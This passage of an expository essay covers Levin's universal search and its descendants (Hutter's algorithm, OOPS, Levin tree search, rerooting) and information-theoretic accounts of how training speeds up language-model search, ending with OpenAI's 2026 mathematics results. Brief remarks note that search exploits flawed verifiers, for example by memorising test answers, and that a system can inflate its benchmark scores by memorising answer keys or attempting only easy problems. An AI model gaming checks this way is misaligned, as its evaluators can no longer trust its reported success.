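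Levin called this only a feeling, and the evidence for it is indirect. The mathematician who proved Fermat's Last Theorem built on centuries of other people's results rather than searching from nothing. Levin also made his question precise by asking whether there is an algorithm for a problem like Tiling that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten, even on some infinite set of cases. If there is, enormous constants are not inevitable, although finding it might still be hard.

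### What "optimal" means

Universal search is optimal in the sense that its overhead does not grow with the size of the problem. Suppose some 60-bit program solves every puzzle of a certain kind in n² steps, where n is the length of the solution in bits. The search then takes at most 2^62 × n² steps, and the factor of 2^62 is the same whether the solution is 10 bits long or a million.

Exhaustive search, which tries every possible n-bit solution, takes up to 2^n steps. It is much faster than universal search for short solutions, but universal search has the better guarantee from n = 75 onwards. At n = 75, either method could take more than 800,000 years at a billion steps a second. At n = 1,000, universal search needs at most about 150 million years, while exhaustive search could need more than 10^300 steps. The theorem is correct, but universal search has the better guarantee only where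 both methods could take too long to be practical.

The guarantee also holds for each individual problem, not only on average. Fermat's factoring method looks for two squares whose difference is the given number. It factors 8,051 on the first attempt, because 90² − 7² = 8,051, so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. Dividing by primes in order takes 23 attempts. For 8,049, however, dividing by primes finds the factor 3 on the second attempt, while Fermat's method needs 1,254. Universal search runs both programs and stays within a fixed factor of whichever is faster on the given number, although the factor depends on that program's length.

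For small numbers, universal search would probably find neither. A program that prints 83 also solves 8,051, and it may be shorter than any program that can factor numbers. Universal search guarantees a solution to the given problem, but not a method that would work on the next one. Factoring methods gain an advantage as numbers grow, because printing a 500-digit factor takes about 1,660 bits if the factor has no shorter description, while a factoring method stays the same length however large the number is.

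Levin turned this trade-off into a measure of how hard a solution is to find. For a solution y to a problem x, it is

Kt(y | x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ T,

over all programs p that produce y from x, where T again includes the check. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 10-bit program that needs a million both give a value of about 30, and both succeed in phase 30. Universal search tries solutions roughly in order of Kt, and the search takes about 2^Kt steps. Levin noted that this makes it possible to ask how hard it is to find a proof of one particular theorem, whereas complexity theory usually deals with whole families of problems. The shortest proof is not always the easiest to find. A longer one that follows a simple pattern can have a much lower Kt.

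Soviet researchers had argued for years about whether brute-force search, which they called *perebor*, could be avoided. Trakhtenbrot found it somewhat ironic that Levin's algorithm is itself a form of brute-force search, though it tries the candidates in a better order.

### The link to P versus NP

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes/no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The best-known open question in computer science is whether the two classes are the same. It was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, when The News International published *AI and P vs NP problem*. Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP.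 Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered this a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

Satisfiability is a standard example of a problem in NP. Given a formula such as

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c),

find values of true or false that make the whole formula true. Here a and c can be true and b false. With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. Every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them.

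If P equals NP, some program can determine in polynomial time whether any given formula has a solution. A slightly longer program can use it to find a solution when one exists. It sets the first variable to true and checks whether the remaining formula still has a solution. If not, it changes the variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable, finding a complete solution to a formula with n variables after n checks.

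This program has some fixed length l, so universal search takes at most 4 × 2^l times as long. That factor is the same for every formula, and a polynomial multiplied by a constant is still a polynomial. So if P equals NP, universal search solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. A programmer could write universal search today without knowing the fast solver. Chen and Flum, who credit the result to the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich, also show the reverse, that if universal search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas, then P equals NP.

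This would not necessarily make the algorithm useful. If the shortest fast solver had 1,000 bits, the bound would contain a factor of more than 10^301. Users would also have trouble knowing when to conclude that a formula has no solution. They would need to know how long the search could take on a formula that has one, which depends on the length and speed of an unknown solver.

Trevisan used the same question to explain why nobody has removed the exponential dependence on the solver's length. A better universal search would have an overhead that grew only as a fixed power of that length, for every solver and every formula. Every satisfiable formula has a solver with the solution written into it, which recognises the formula and prints the answer. This solver is only slightly longer than the formula and runs very quickly, so the better search would have to match its speed up to a polynomial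 factor. It would then solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, which is possible only if P equals NP.

### Problems it cannot handle

Levin's theorem applies only when a solution exists. If universal search is used to find a factor of a prime number other than 1 and itself, or to complete a sudoku that has no solution, every output fails the check and the search runs forever. One remedy is to run an exhaustive search alongside it, which stops when no candidates are left. This at most doubles the time for problems that have a solution, but establishing that no solution exists can take as long as trying every candidate. Prime numbers have a better remedy, since fast tests can establish that a number is prime without searching for factors. No such shortcut is known for satisfiability. Trakhtenbrot listed as an open question whether any algorithm could be optimal for both positive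 and negative answers.

The other requirement is a verifier that is fast and correct. A traveller can easily check that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, but checking that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Solomonoff adapted the search to such problems by setting a time limit and asking for the best result found before it expires, which may not be the best possible.

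The theorem guarantees only an output that passes the verifier, so if the verifier has a flaw, universal search is likely to exploit it. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the verifier tests it on three short lists. A program that stores the three correct answers would pass, and the search might well reach it before any program that can sort.

A slow verifier causes a different problem, because the search may have to check a huge number of outputs. Hutter's example is multiplying two large tables of numbers, where, as far as he knew, checking an answer took as long as the fastest known way of computing it. He designed another algorithm for such cases, which looks for programs with a proof of correctness, so it does not have to check each output.

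## Versions of universal search that cost less

Universal search gives a program of length l a share of 2^(−l) of the time, but the proof of its bound requires only that the shares add up to at most 1. Any other weights π(p) with that property will also work. If phase i gives each program p up to 2^i × π(p) steps, a solver that needs T steps, including the check, ends the search within

4T / π(p)

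steps. The search overhead is therefore about 1/π(p). With the usual weights, a 60-bit solver has an overhead of about 10^18. If its weight rises to one in a thousand, the overhead falls to about a thousand.

However, the total weight is limited, so at most a thousand programs can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more and the low overhead that comes with it. In *From Levin's Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search*, Ming Li (2026) concludes that "universality is not free", because the computation needed in practice depends on how well the designer chooses the weights and how to encode candidates. Every faster version of universal search either raises π for programs that turn out to be useful or moves the work somewhere else.

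### Searching for proofs as well as programs

Hutter's algorithm moves the cost. It starts with a program p* that computes some function, perhaps hopelessly slowly, or with an exact specification of the function. It also needs a formal system for writing proofs. Three processes then run side by side:

1. Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs, shortest first. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on an input x. When it finds one, it adds p and t_p to a list.
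2. Process B gets 10% of the time and calculates the listed time bounds for the input in question. It gives shorter programs and bounds more time, as universal search does, and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
3. Process C gets 80% of the time. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching to a better program at the start of a run if B has found one. It prints the first answer it gets.

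Every program on the list comes with a proof, so the algorithm needs no verifier. For every program p that has the required proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time_tp(x) + c_p,

where time_tp(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound t_p(x), and d_p and c_p do not depend on the input.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its runs double in length, so the first run longer than t_p(x) is at most twice as long as t_p(x), and all the runs together are at most four times as long. C gets four-fifths of the total time, so the total is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). The middle term matters little for large inputs if the bound is a simple formula such as 2n³, which a computer can evaluate almost at once. The last term covers the time A needs to reach the right proof.

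If someone could prove that an undiscovered method multiplies two n × n matrices in n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would already multiply them in about five times as many steps for large enough n.

### Blum's speed-up theorem

A theorem Manuel Blum published in 1967 seems to rule this out. Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The faster programs keep getting longer, and no algorithm can generate the whole series.

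Hutter's algorithm does not contradict Blum's theorem, because its speed guarantee covers only programs that have a proof of correctness. On any of Blum's problems, some correct program q is faster than Hutter's algorithm by more than any constant factor. If the formal system contained a proof that q is correct, process A would eventually find it, and the algorithm would stay within a constant factor of q. So q must be a correct program whose correctness the system cannot prove.

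The algorithm cannot put itself on its own list either, because a proof that it always agrees with p* would also prove the formal system consistent. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

Hutter thinks the restriction to provable programs is often a minor limitation, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works. He adds that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Much of what people want from AI falls into this category, since nobody has a formal specification of a good translation or useful advice.

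The main price is the constant c_p. For a proof of l bits it is roughly

40 × 2^(l+1) × l²,

if checking a proof takes about l² steps. A proof of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 typed characters, gives a constant of roughly 10^309 steps. The last line of the proof has to contain the program, so the proof is always longer than the program. If a 60-bit solver has a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's algorithm has a better guarantee than universal search only when the solver itself needs more than about 10^290 steps.

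The saving follows from the theory and does not depend on a lucky choice of language or tasks, but no computer could run long enough to benefit from it. Hutter notes that someone solving the same problem for many inputs incurs the constant only once, and that a good theorem prover might find the proof much faster than a search through all possible proofs.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Universal search and Hutter's algorithm both start from nothing on every new problem. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) presents OOPS, a system meant to reduce this overhead by reusing what it has already found. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite" and argues that constants matter in practice.

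OOPS solves a series of tasks in a fixed order. It permanently stores each successful program, and later programs can run the stored code or copy and edit it. For each new task, it divides its time equally between two searches. The first tries adding instructions to the end of the most recent successful program. It tests these extended programs only on the new task, because the old program finishes the earlier tasks before it reaches the added instructions. The second search tries fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks so far.

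If a solver has probability P and needs k steps, OOPS finds a solution within about 8k/P steps. Splitting the time, doubling the time limit after each failure, and undoing the changes that failed programs made to memory each contribute a factor of 2, which gives the 8. P has the same role as π(p), and stored code can raise it because a short instruction can call a long program. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which changes the search while it runs.

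Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. A short recursive program can generate all of them by moving the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others onto it.

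Without training, OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi with more than three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first. Task n required a program that could write k 1s followed by k 2s for every k up to n. OOPS solved the first five tasks by adding one clumsy patch after another. At the sixth, it found a short recursive program that also solved the remaining 24. All 30 tasks took about 0.3 days.

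OOPS then began the Hanoi tasks. It solved the puzzle with one disk in less than a millisecond and with two disks after more than a day. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program that worked for three disks and for any other number. The experiment ended after about four days, when OOPS had solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks.

Training helped because the first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the program for 1s and 2s. The other seven, which solve the puzzle, include several of those instructions, so the whole program has a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11. Without the earlier solution, the seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14. The overhead 1/P therefore fell from about 2 × 10^13 to about 10^10. Schmidhuber estimates that training made the search roughly a thousand times faster and saved several years.

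The method for reusing code is general, but most of this saving depended on the tasks and the language. Schmidhuber chose training tasks that, like the puzzle, have a recursive solution. He supplied special instructions for moving a disk and swapping the roles of the pegs, and raised the probabilities of the instructions that make them easy to use. He also calculated that if the language contained only the seven instructions the solution needs, all equally likely, the solution's probability would be 1.2 × 10^−6. That is about 13,000 times higher than training had achieved, and the system would not need to train on easier tasks first. But that language would not be universal.

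Earlier solutions did not always help OOPS with later tasks. For example, the patched programs for the first five training tasks contributed nothing to the recursive program that replaced them. Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than attempting the final task directly, and OOPS cannot invent a good series itself.

Search time also still grows exponentially with the amount of new code each task requires. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might take about a minute to find 200 bits of new code for a solver that runs for 10^20 steps. He expects 300 bits to stay out of reach for centuries.

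### A language containing a few good solvers

A designer can also give up universality. *Towards Practical Universal Search* (Schaul and Schmidhuber, 2010) keeps the schedule of universal search but lets the language contain any set of programs, however small. If the language contains only one program, the search has no overhead, but it can solve only the problems that program solves.

The test used 100 satisfiability problems with 250 variables each, and half the problems had no solution. The existing solver G2WSAT was fast when a solution existed but never stopped when there was none. Satz-Rand, another existing solver, could handle both cases but was slower. G2WSAT's running time also depends on its random seed, the number that determines its random choices. The language gave a third of the time to Satz-Rand, a third to G2WSAT with one seed, and the rest to G2WSAT with other seeds.

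The combination is never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers. Schaul and Schmidhuber obtained this low factor by choosing a language that contained only those two solvers, which experts had already written, so the search could not find a third.

Trying several seeds can itself save time. Suppose a randomised program takes one second on half of its runs and 1,024 seconds on the other half. A single run takes 512.5 seconds on average. If the search gives half its time to the first seed, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, the average falls to 12 seconds, because one of the first few seeds probably gives a one-second run. The schedule saves time in this way only if the program's running time varies widely between seeds.

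Schaul and Schmidhuber point out that a designer can keep the original universal language as a fallback by giving its programs slightly longer codes. One extra bit per program frees half the time for special-purpose solvers and only doubles the overhead of everything else. The system is then universal in theory, but in practice it will solve almost nothing that the special solvers cannot.

### Searching through moves instead of programs

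Levin tree search applies the same idea to sequences of actions. It needs a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in a given situation. The probability π of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions. According to Li, action sequences replace universal search's programs, the policy replaces its length-based weights, and simulating the actions to see whether they reach the goal replaces its verifier.

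Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced the method. It always continues from the sequence with the lowest value of

d / π,

where d is the number of actions. Continuing from a sequence, by generating every situation one action further on, is called an expansion. If a solution has d actions and probability π, the search needs at most about d/π expansions to reach it.

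The proof resembles the one for universal search. Let c be the value of d/π for the solution. Every sequence that the search expands earlier has a value of at most c, so its length is at most c times its probability. The probabilities of the sequences at the ends of the branches add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most c. The search has therefore made at most c expansions.

Ranking sequences by probability alone would not work. If one choice with a probability of 1/2 leads into an endless corridor with no further choices, every point in the corridor also has a probability of 1/2, so a search that always continued from the most probable sequence could follow the corridor forever. Including the length in the formula eventually ranks other branches ahead of the corridor, much as universal search limits the time it gives a program that never stops.

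For a solution of 20 moves with four options at each move, a policy that gives every option equal probability has a bound of about 22 trillion expansions. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is about 165. If it gives just one of those correct moves a probability of 0.001 instead, the bound rises to about 148,000. The overhead is still exponential, but in the negative log of the solution's probability under the policy rather than in the length of a program.

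Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck against a wall. The search solved 88 levels with a policy that treated all moves equally and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level. A neural network that chose moves without search solved about two-thirds of the levels. Levin tree search solved all 1,000 when it used the network as its policy.

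Levin tree search needed 6.6 million expansions in total, but training the network had already taken 3.5 billion steps. LAMA, a general planning program that needed no such training, also solved every level, with 3.2 million expansions. Levin tree search was ahead of LAMA on 998 levels but used more than half its total on the other two. The network had learned only from easier levels, so it probably assigned very low probabilities to the right moves on the hardest ones. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy reduced the total to 5 million.

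The theory guarantees that a good policy makes the search fast, but it does not explain how to get one. In this experiment, the policy came from extensive practice on levels of the same kind. The method also assumes a single player and actions with completely predictable results.

### Training the policy to shorten the search

The bound can also serve as a training objective. In *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023) added up d/π over the solutions found so far and adjusted the policy to minimize the sum. Training began with problems the search could already solve, and each round of solutions improved the policy for harder ones.

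A large set of simple predictors replaced the neural network. Each predictor's input is only a small part of the puzzle. For Rubik's cube, this might be two of the small pieces, or only the previous move. The policy multiplies the predictions together, so a single very low prediction for a move can nearly rule it out. With this design, training can find the best settings for a given set of solutions, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

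The largest difference was on a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles. Levin tree search with a neural network had solved fewer than 1% of the test problems, while the new version solved all of them in an average of 5,667 expansions. Both used the same search method and the same 50,000 training problems, so most of the gain came from how the policy represented the puzzle, although the two versions also differed in how they could optimise the policy. The researchers designed the predictors by hand for each type of puzzle.

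On Rubik's cube, the new version needed 498 expansions on average, compared with about 600,000 for an earlier system, DeepCubeA. But DeepCubeA searched for short solutions, and its solutions averaged about 22 moves, compared with 82 for the new version.

### Dividing a solution into stages

Long solutions are hard to find even with a good policy, because the probability of producing the whole solution shrinks with every move. Someone who has to guess a lock's 12-digit code all at once faces 10^12 possibilities. If the lock clicks after every three correct digits, four searches of 1,000 possibilities each are enough.

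Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, built this into the method. Their version in effect starts a new search from every situation it reaches and divides the time among these searches. A component called a rerooter decides how much time each one gets. If the original search takes time T, the new version takes time proportional to

q × T^(1/q)

in the best case, where q is the number of useful starting points. With T = 10^12 and q = 4, that is 4,000, as for the lock. The best case requires a rerooter that recognises real progress, as the click does.

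Orseau and colleagues left open how to obtain such a rerooter. Tuero, Buro and colleagues tried several ways in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026). One rerooter groups situations into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them, like rooms joined by doors, and favours clusters that the search has hardly explored. Another favours situations that a neural network estimates to be close to the goal, and a hybrid combines the two. The table gives the average number of expansions on test problems. Weighted A* is an older search method that also uses an estimate of the distance to the goal.

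| Puzzle | Weighted A* | Levin tree search | Clusters only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, find keys) | 481 | 195,451 | 131 | 93 |
| CraftWorld (make tools from materials) | 1,888 | 306,224 | 8,803 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban | 1,201 | 1,914 | 2,579 | 1,736 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 180,381 | 217 | 84 | 56 |

The original method solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash problems, probably because it had not learned a useful policy within the time allowed for training. Every other combination in the table solved all its test problems.

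Part of the hybrid's advantage in BoulderDash and CraftWorld may come from its estimate of the distance to the goal, since weighted A* also did well there. But the clusters-only version had no such estimate and still reduced expansions in CraftWorld by a factor of about 35. In Sokoban, the clusters-only version needed more expansions than the original method, and the hybrid saved only about 9%. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the clusters are weaker in Sokoban. A door or a key marks a clear stage in BoulderDash, whereas a box on the right square in Sokoban may still have to move again.

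Rerooting can, in theory, make search exponentially faster, but whether it does depends on the structure of the task. Li expects Levin-style search to have trouble with games as large as Go, which probably have no simple general solution.

Each of these policies also covers only one type of puzzle. Training on Sokoban does not help with Rubik's cube, so every new domain requires training again. A policy with much wider knowledge could avoid this, and *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) takes its policy from a language model.

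## How learning from data shortens the search

Universal search gets faster when useful programs have more weight, but those programs must first be identified. From the 1980s, Ray Solomonoff planned a machine that would learn which programs are useful from problems it had already solved. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he calls one version "The Baby Machine". It starts with a very good learning algorithm and little knowledge of any particular problem. Its first problems are very simple, and it uses their solutions to build a probability distribution that guides its search on harder ones.

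Suppose a programming language has 32 instructions, so that each takes 5 bits, and a solver for a new problem consists of 12 of them. The solver takes 60 bits and has a weight of 2^−60. If nine of its instructions form a block that also appeared in many earlier solutions, the machine can turn that block into a single new instruction. The solver then has only four instructions and takes about 20 bits. Its weight rises by a factor of

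2^−20 / 2^−60 = 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12,

and the search overhead falls by the same factor, about a trillion. For the 1,000-step solver considered earlier, the longest possible search shrinks from 75,000 years to two seconds.

Programs that don't use the block take somewhat longer to find. With 33 instructions to choose from, each takes slightly more than 5 bits to specify, so finding a 12-instruction program without the block takes about 45% longer.

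The machine can learn only from problems it manages to solve, so the order of the problems matters. In a later paper on how to achieve AGI, Solomonoff proposed "training sequences", series of problems designed by a teacher to give the machine problem-solving knowledge. Schmidhuber's 30 training tasks for the Towers of Hanoi were such a sequence, and he had to choose them with the final puzzle in mind. Language models, in contrast, learn from a huge body of text and code that nobody arranged to prepare them for one particular puzzle.

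### A language model as a random process

Achille and Soatto, of Amazon Web Services, extended Solomonoff's idea to language models. They consider tasks that have a verifier, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Trying every possible answer eventually solves any such task that has a solution. Training therefore cannot improve a system's eventual accuracy, but it can shorten the search.

Universal search runs programs, and a model's chain of thought doesn't look much like a program. In one example, a model has to find the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. It recalls a theorem that limits the possible whole-number zeros, tries 1, −1 and 2, finds that 2 works, and factors what remains to get the other zeros, −12 and 5. The chain of thought mixes instructions with results, and the model chooses each step based on the earlier ones.

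Achille and Soatto treat this as a random process whose state is what the network has computed from the text so far. Each step draws another token from the model's probabilities, and the process ends when the model is ready to answer.

The time such a process needs is hard to measure because lucky guesses make individual runs short. For example, to find a 30-bit password by trial and error, a system can guess some of the bits at random and then try every combination of the rest.

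| Bits guessed | Attempts in one run | Chance that the run succeeds | Attempts divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 billion |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion |

The last column stays the same because guessing does not make the task easier. Achille and Soatto therefore define the "proper time" needed to reach an answer as the smallest value of

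T(h) / ν(h)

over all chains of reasoning h that reach it. T(h) is the length of the chain and ν(h) is its probability. This is the same ratio that Levin tree search uses to rank sequences of moves. By nearly the same proof, an ordinary program that can look up the model's probabilities can find the answer in at most about twice the proper time.

Running the model repeatedly until it succeeds does not guarantee an average running time close to the proper time. If 99% of runs finish in 100 steps and 1% go on forever, the average running time is infinite, although the proper time is only about 101 steps. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver and needs a search procedure around it that divides time among several attempts.

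Proper time also counts only the best single chain, which suits finding a password better than finding a proof, because a proof can take many forms. If a model gives each token of a correct 10,000-token proof a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact text with a probability of about 10^−458, yet half of its runs might produce a correct proof. For such tasks, Achille and Soatto divide the length of a run by the chance that it reaches any correct answer, which gives 20,000 tokens in this example. They prove their main results for single chains and state that the results extend to this second measure.

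### Information as speed

If training on data D raises the probability of a successful chain h from ν(h) to ν(h|D), its proper time falls by the same factor, because its length is unchanged. Hence

log₂(speed-up) = log₂(1/ν(h)) − log₂(1/ν(h|D)).

Each term on the right is the number of bits needed to encode h using the model's probabilities. The difference is the number of bits the data saves, which Achille and Soatto call the information that the data and the solution share. A drop from 60 bits to 20 means 40 bits of shared information and a search that is 2^40 times faster. They acknowledge that this follows from simple algebra once proper time is defined.

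A prompt shortens the search in the same way as training data. Ten useful bits in a hint make the search about a thousand times faster, and if the prompt contains the whole plan, the model only has to carry it out.

The theorem has a more ambitious form, in which the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information

I(h : D) = K(h) − K(h|D),

where K(h|D) is the length of the shortest program that produces h from D. This form replaces the model with an ideal compressor, and it is less secure. A real model may start out far worse than the ideal. If it needs 1,000 bits for a chain with a Kolmogorov complexity of 60, training can save more than 900 bits, though the formula allows at most about 60.

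Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A short program that tries every chain of reasoning until one passes the check will produce a solution, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe. Some solution therefore always has a description not much longer than the task itself, and by that measure training data adds almost nothing, as Achille and Soatto note in their introduction. They use the ideal quantity as a proxy for what learning could achieve in the long run. The equation that uses the model's own probabilities is exact, and it is the one that applies to systems people can build.

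### Simple and complex sources of data

Achille and Soatto next ask how much a system can gain from more data. Suppose one process q independently generates the past solutions and the new one. The past solutions can help with the new one only through what they reveal about q, and nobody can learn more about q than its full description. Therefore

log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q).

For example, a short program can generate endless arithmetic worksheets, but a student who has learned its rules gains nothing from more of them.

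When the task distribution favours short programs, so that every extra bit halves a solution's weight, some search methods can beat others, but the bound implies that an ideal learner has almost nothing to learn from experience. Solutions drawn from this distribution may be complicated, but a few lines define the distribution itself, so K(q) is tiny. Each solution is in effect a fresh random program. After a million of them, the chance that they share more than 40 bits with the next one is at most about one in a million, multiplied by a constant.

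Human writing seems to be different. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text keeps growing with their length n, in proportion to n^β. For natural language β is about 0.8, so doubling the length raises the shared information by about 74%. Achille and Soatto explain this with an imaginary world that contains unlimited fixed facts. Texts mention a few facts constantly and most very rarely. However much a system has read, the next page may contain a fact it will need later.

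This is why they conclude that complex data helps more than simple data. The bound supports a weaker claim, because it limits the speed-up without guaranteeing one. A source that repeats the same million random digits is complex, but learning the digits won't help prove a theorem. Complex data helps only if its complexity comes from information that later solutions use. A low limit also does not always matter in practice, since a K(q) of only 100 bits still allows a speed-up of 2^100, or about 10^30.

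From a generalised form of Hilberg's law, Achille and Soatto derive a formula for the speed-up after training on n tokens:

log(speed-up) = T^β − βT / n^(1−β),

where T is the length of the solution. Longer solutions gain more, and the second term shrinks as the training data grows. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for about 100,000 training tokens, and add that this is far too low for a model trained from scratch. But the estimate does not follow from their formula. They state that the required data grows as T^(1/(1−β)), which is T^5 when β is 0.8, and then calculate with T^1.25. The fifth power gives 10^20 tokens.

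The formula is proven only for data that follow the law. The law describes text, but a chain of reasoning that solves a new problem may have much less in common with past writing than one page has with the next.

### Success without insight

Achille and Soatto call systems that rely on brute force instead of learning "savants". With more computing power, systems could keep scoring higher on a benchmark while relying less and less on what they have learned. Accuracy alone also doesn't distinguish a system that solves 90 out of 100 problems in an hour from one that takes a year to solve the same number. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead.

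Their theorem supports part of this proposal. A system that finds a solution 2^40 times faster than it did before training must have gained 40 bits of information about that solution. But those bits may be the answer itself, and a system that has memorised an answer key is extremely fast with no more insight than a savant. The measure is therefore useful only on problems whose answers were not in the training data. It also needs a specified set of problems, since a system can raise its success rate by attempting only easy ones.

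### Models paired with a checker

Several systems combine a language model with an automatic checker in roughly the way the theory describes. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model proposes new versions of a program, and an evaluator runs and scores them. The best programs go into later prompts, so the system learns during the search even though the model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, applies the same loop to larger programs. But a score is less informative than a yes-or-no answer because it doesn't show whether a better program exists.

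The mathematics results OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are a harder test. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

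The discrete Fourier transform converts a list of n numbers, such as samples of a sound, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. Calculating these strengths one at a time takes about n² operations in total. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million samples, that is roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

OpenAI's new algorithm needs about n(log n)^(1−ε) operations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes it as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. But ε is only 10^−13 (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*), so for a million samples the algorithm saves about three in every ten trillion operations, even if it adds no overhead.

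A much larger improvement followed on 24 November. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI found a method that needs little more than n√(log n) operations, and proved that no method can need fewer than a constant times n√(log n). Both results apply to a standard model that counts only weighted sums of two numbers. At a million samples, the new method could reduce the number of operations by at most a factor of four to five, and the hidden constant factors may well cancel this saving. The task was to lower the growth rate, so a checker for it accepts a method even if it has no practical use.

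### Where the solution came from

The theory predicts that a model will find a solution quickly if it can assemble much of the solution from familiar parts. The multiplication algorithm in the October release, which depends on a faster Fourier transform, fits this description well. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that the algorithm builds directly on a method he and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021.

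vitalik.eth (2026), in *What AI math is like*, goes through the construction. It arranges the numbers in a grid with one axis for each of several primes, so that a 15-point transform becomes a 3-by-5 grid. Rader's algorithm, a known method, breaks the transform along each axis into simple steps that combine two numbers. The new algorithm performs these steps along many axes at once, which turns them into another well-known operation, the Walsh transform. It then uses a new trick to compute large batches of Walsh transforms slightly faster than before.

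People had already looked for savings of this kind. Alman and Rao, in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, reduced the main term in the number of arithmetic operations for the Walsh transform by 1/24. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's Fourier result, cites their paper.

But the literature also contained discouraging information. Harvey recalls that mathematicians widely believed that n log n was the best possible running time for multiplication. Training can lower the probability of a correct solution, so shared information can be negative in the exact version of the theorem. The papers that supplied the parts may also have made a model less likely to try combining them. Prompting the model for a faster algorithm could have offset this.

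Some results do not look like new arrangements of old parts. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in the same release uses a completely new and bizarre code. This is consistent with the theory, since a construction can seem alien to an expert and still be probable under the model. But the theory can easily fit any outcome, because once a model has solved a checkable problem quickly, the equation implies that it gave the solution a high probability, whatever the reason.

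A developer could learn more by training two copies of a model, leaving the work on Walsh transforms out of one copy's data, and comparing how long each takes to find the algorithm. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's model, which was still unreleased in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that they also lack most of the prompts, since OpenAI published only ten. If each useful bit in a prompt halves the search, it is hard to tell without the missing prompts how much the model contributed and how much the prompt writers did.

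### How much of it was brute force

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate this at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. With that many tokens, a search with no learned preferences that tested one candidate per token could try only the strings of up to about 24 bits, or three typed characters. Many of the proofs fill dozens of pages, so such a search cannot have found them. The model's training and the prompts must have ruled out nearly all the alternatives.

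The average may leave out the time spent on failed attempts. The model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result took about 32 hours of thinking rather than three, and a measure of success per unit of time would use the higher figure. Some results also needed much more than the average. OpenAI stated that its advance on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing.

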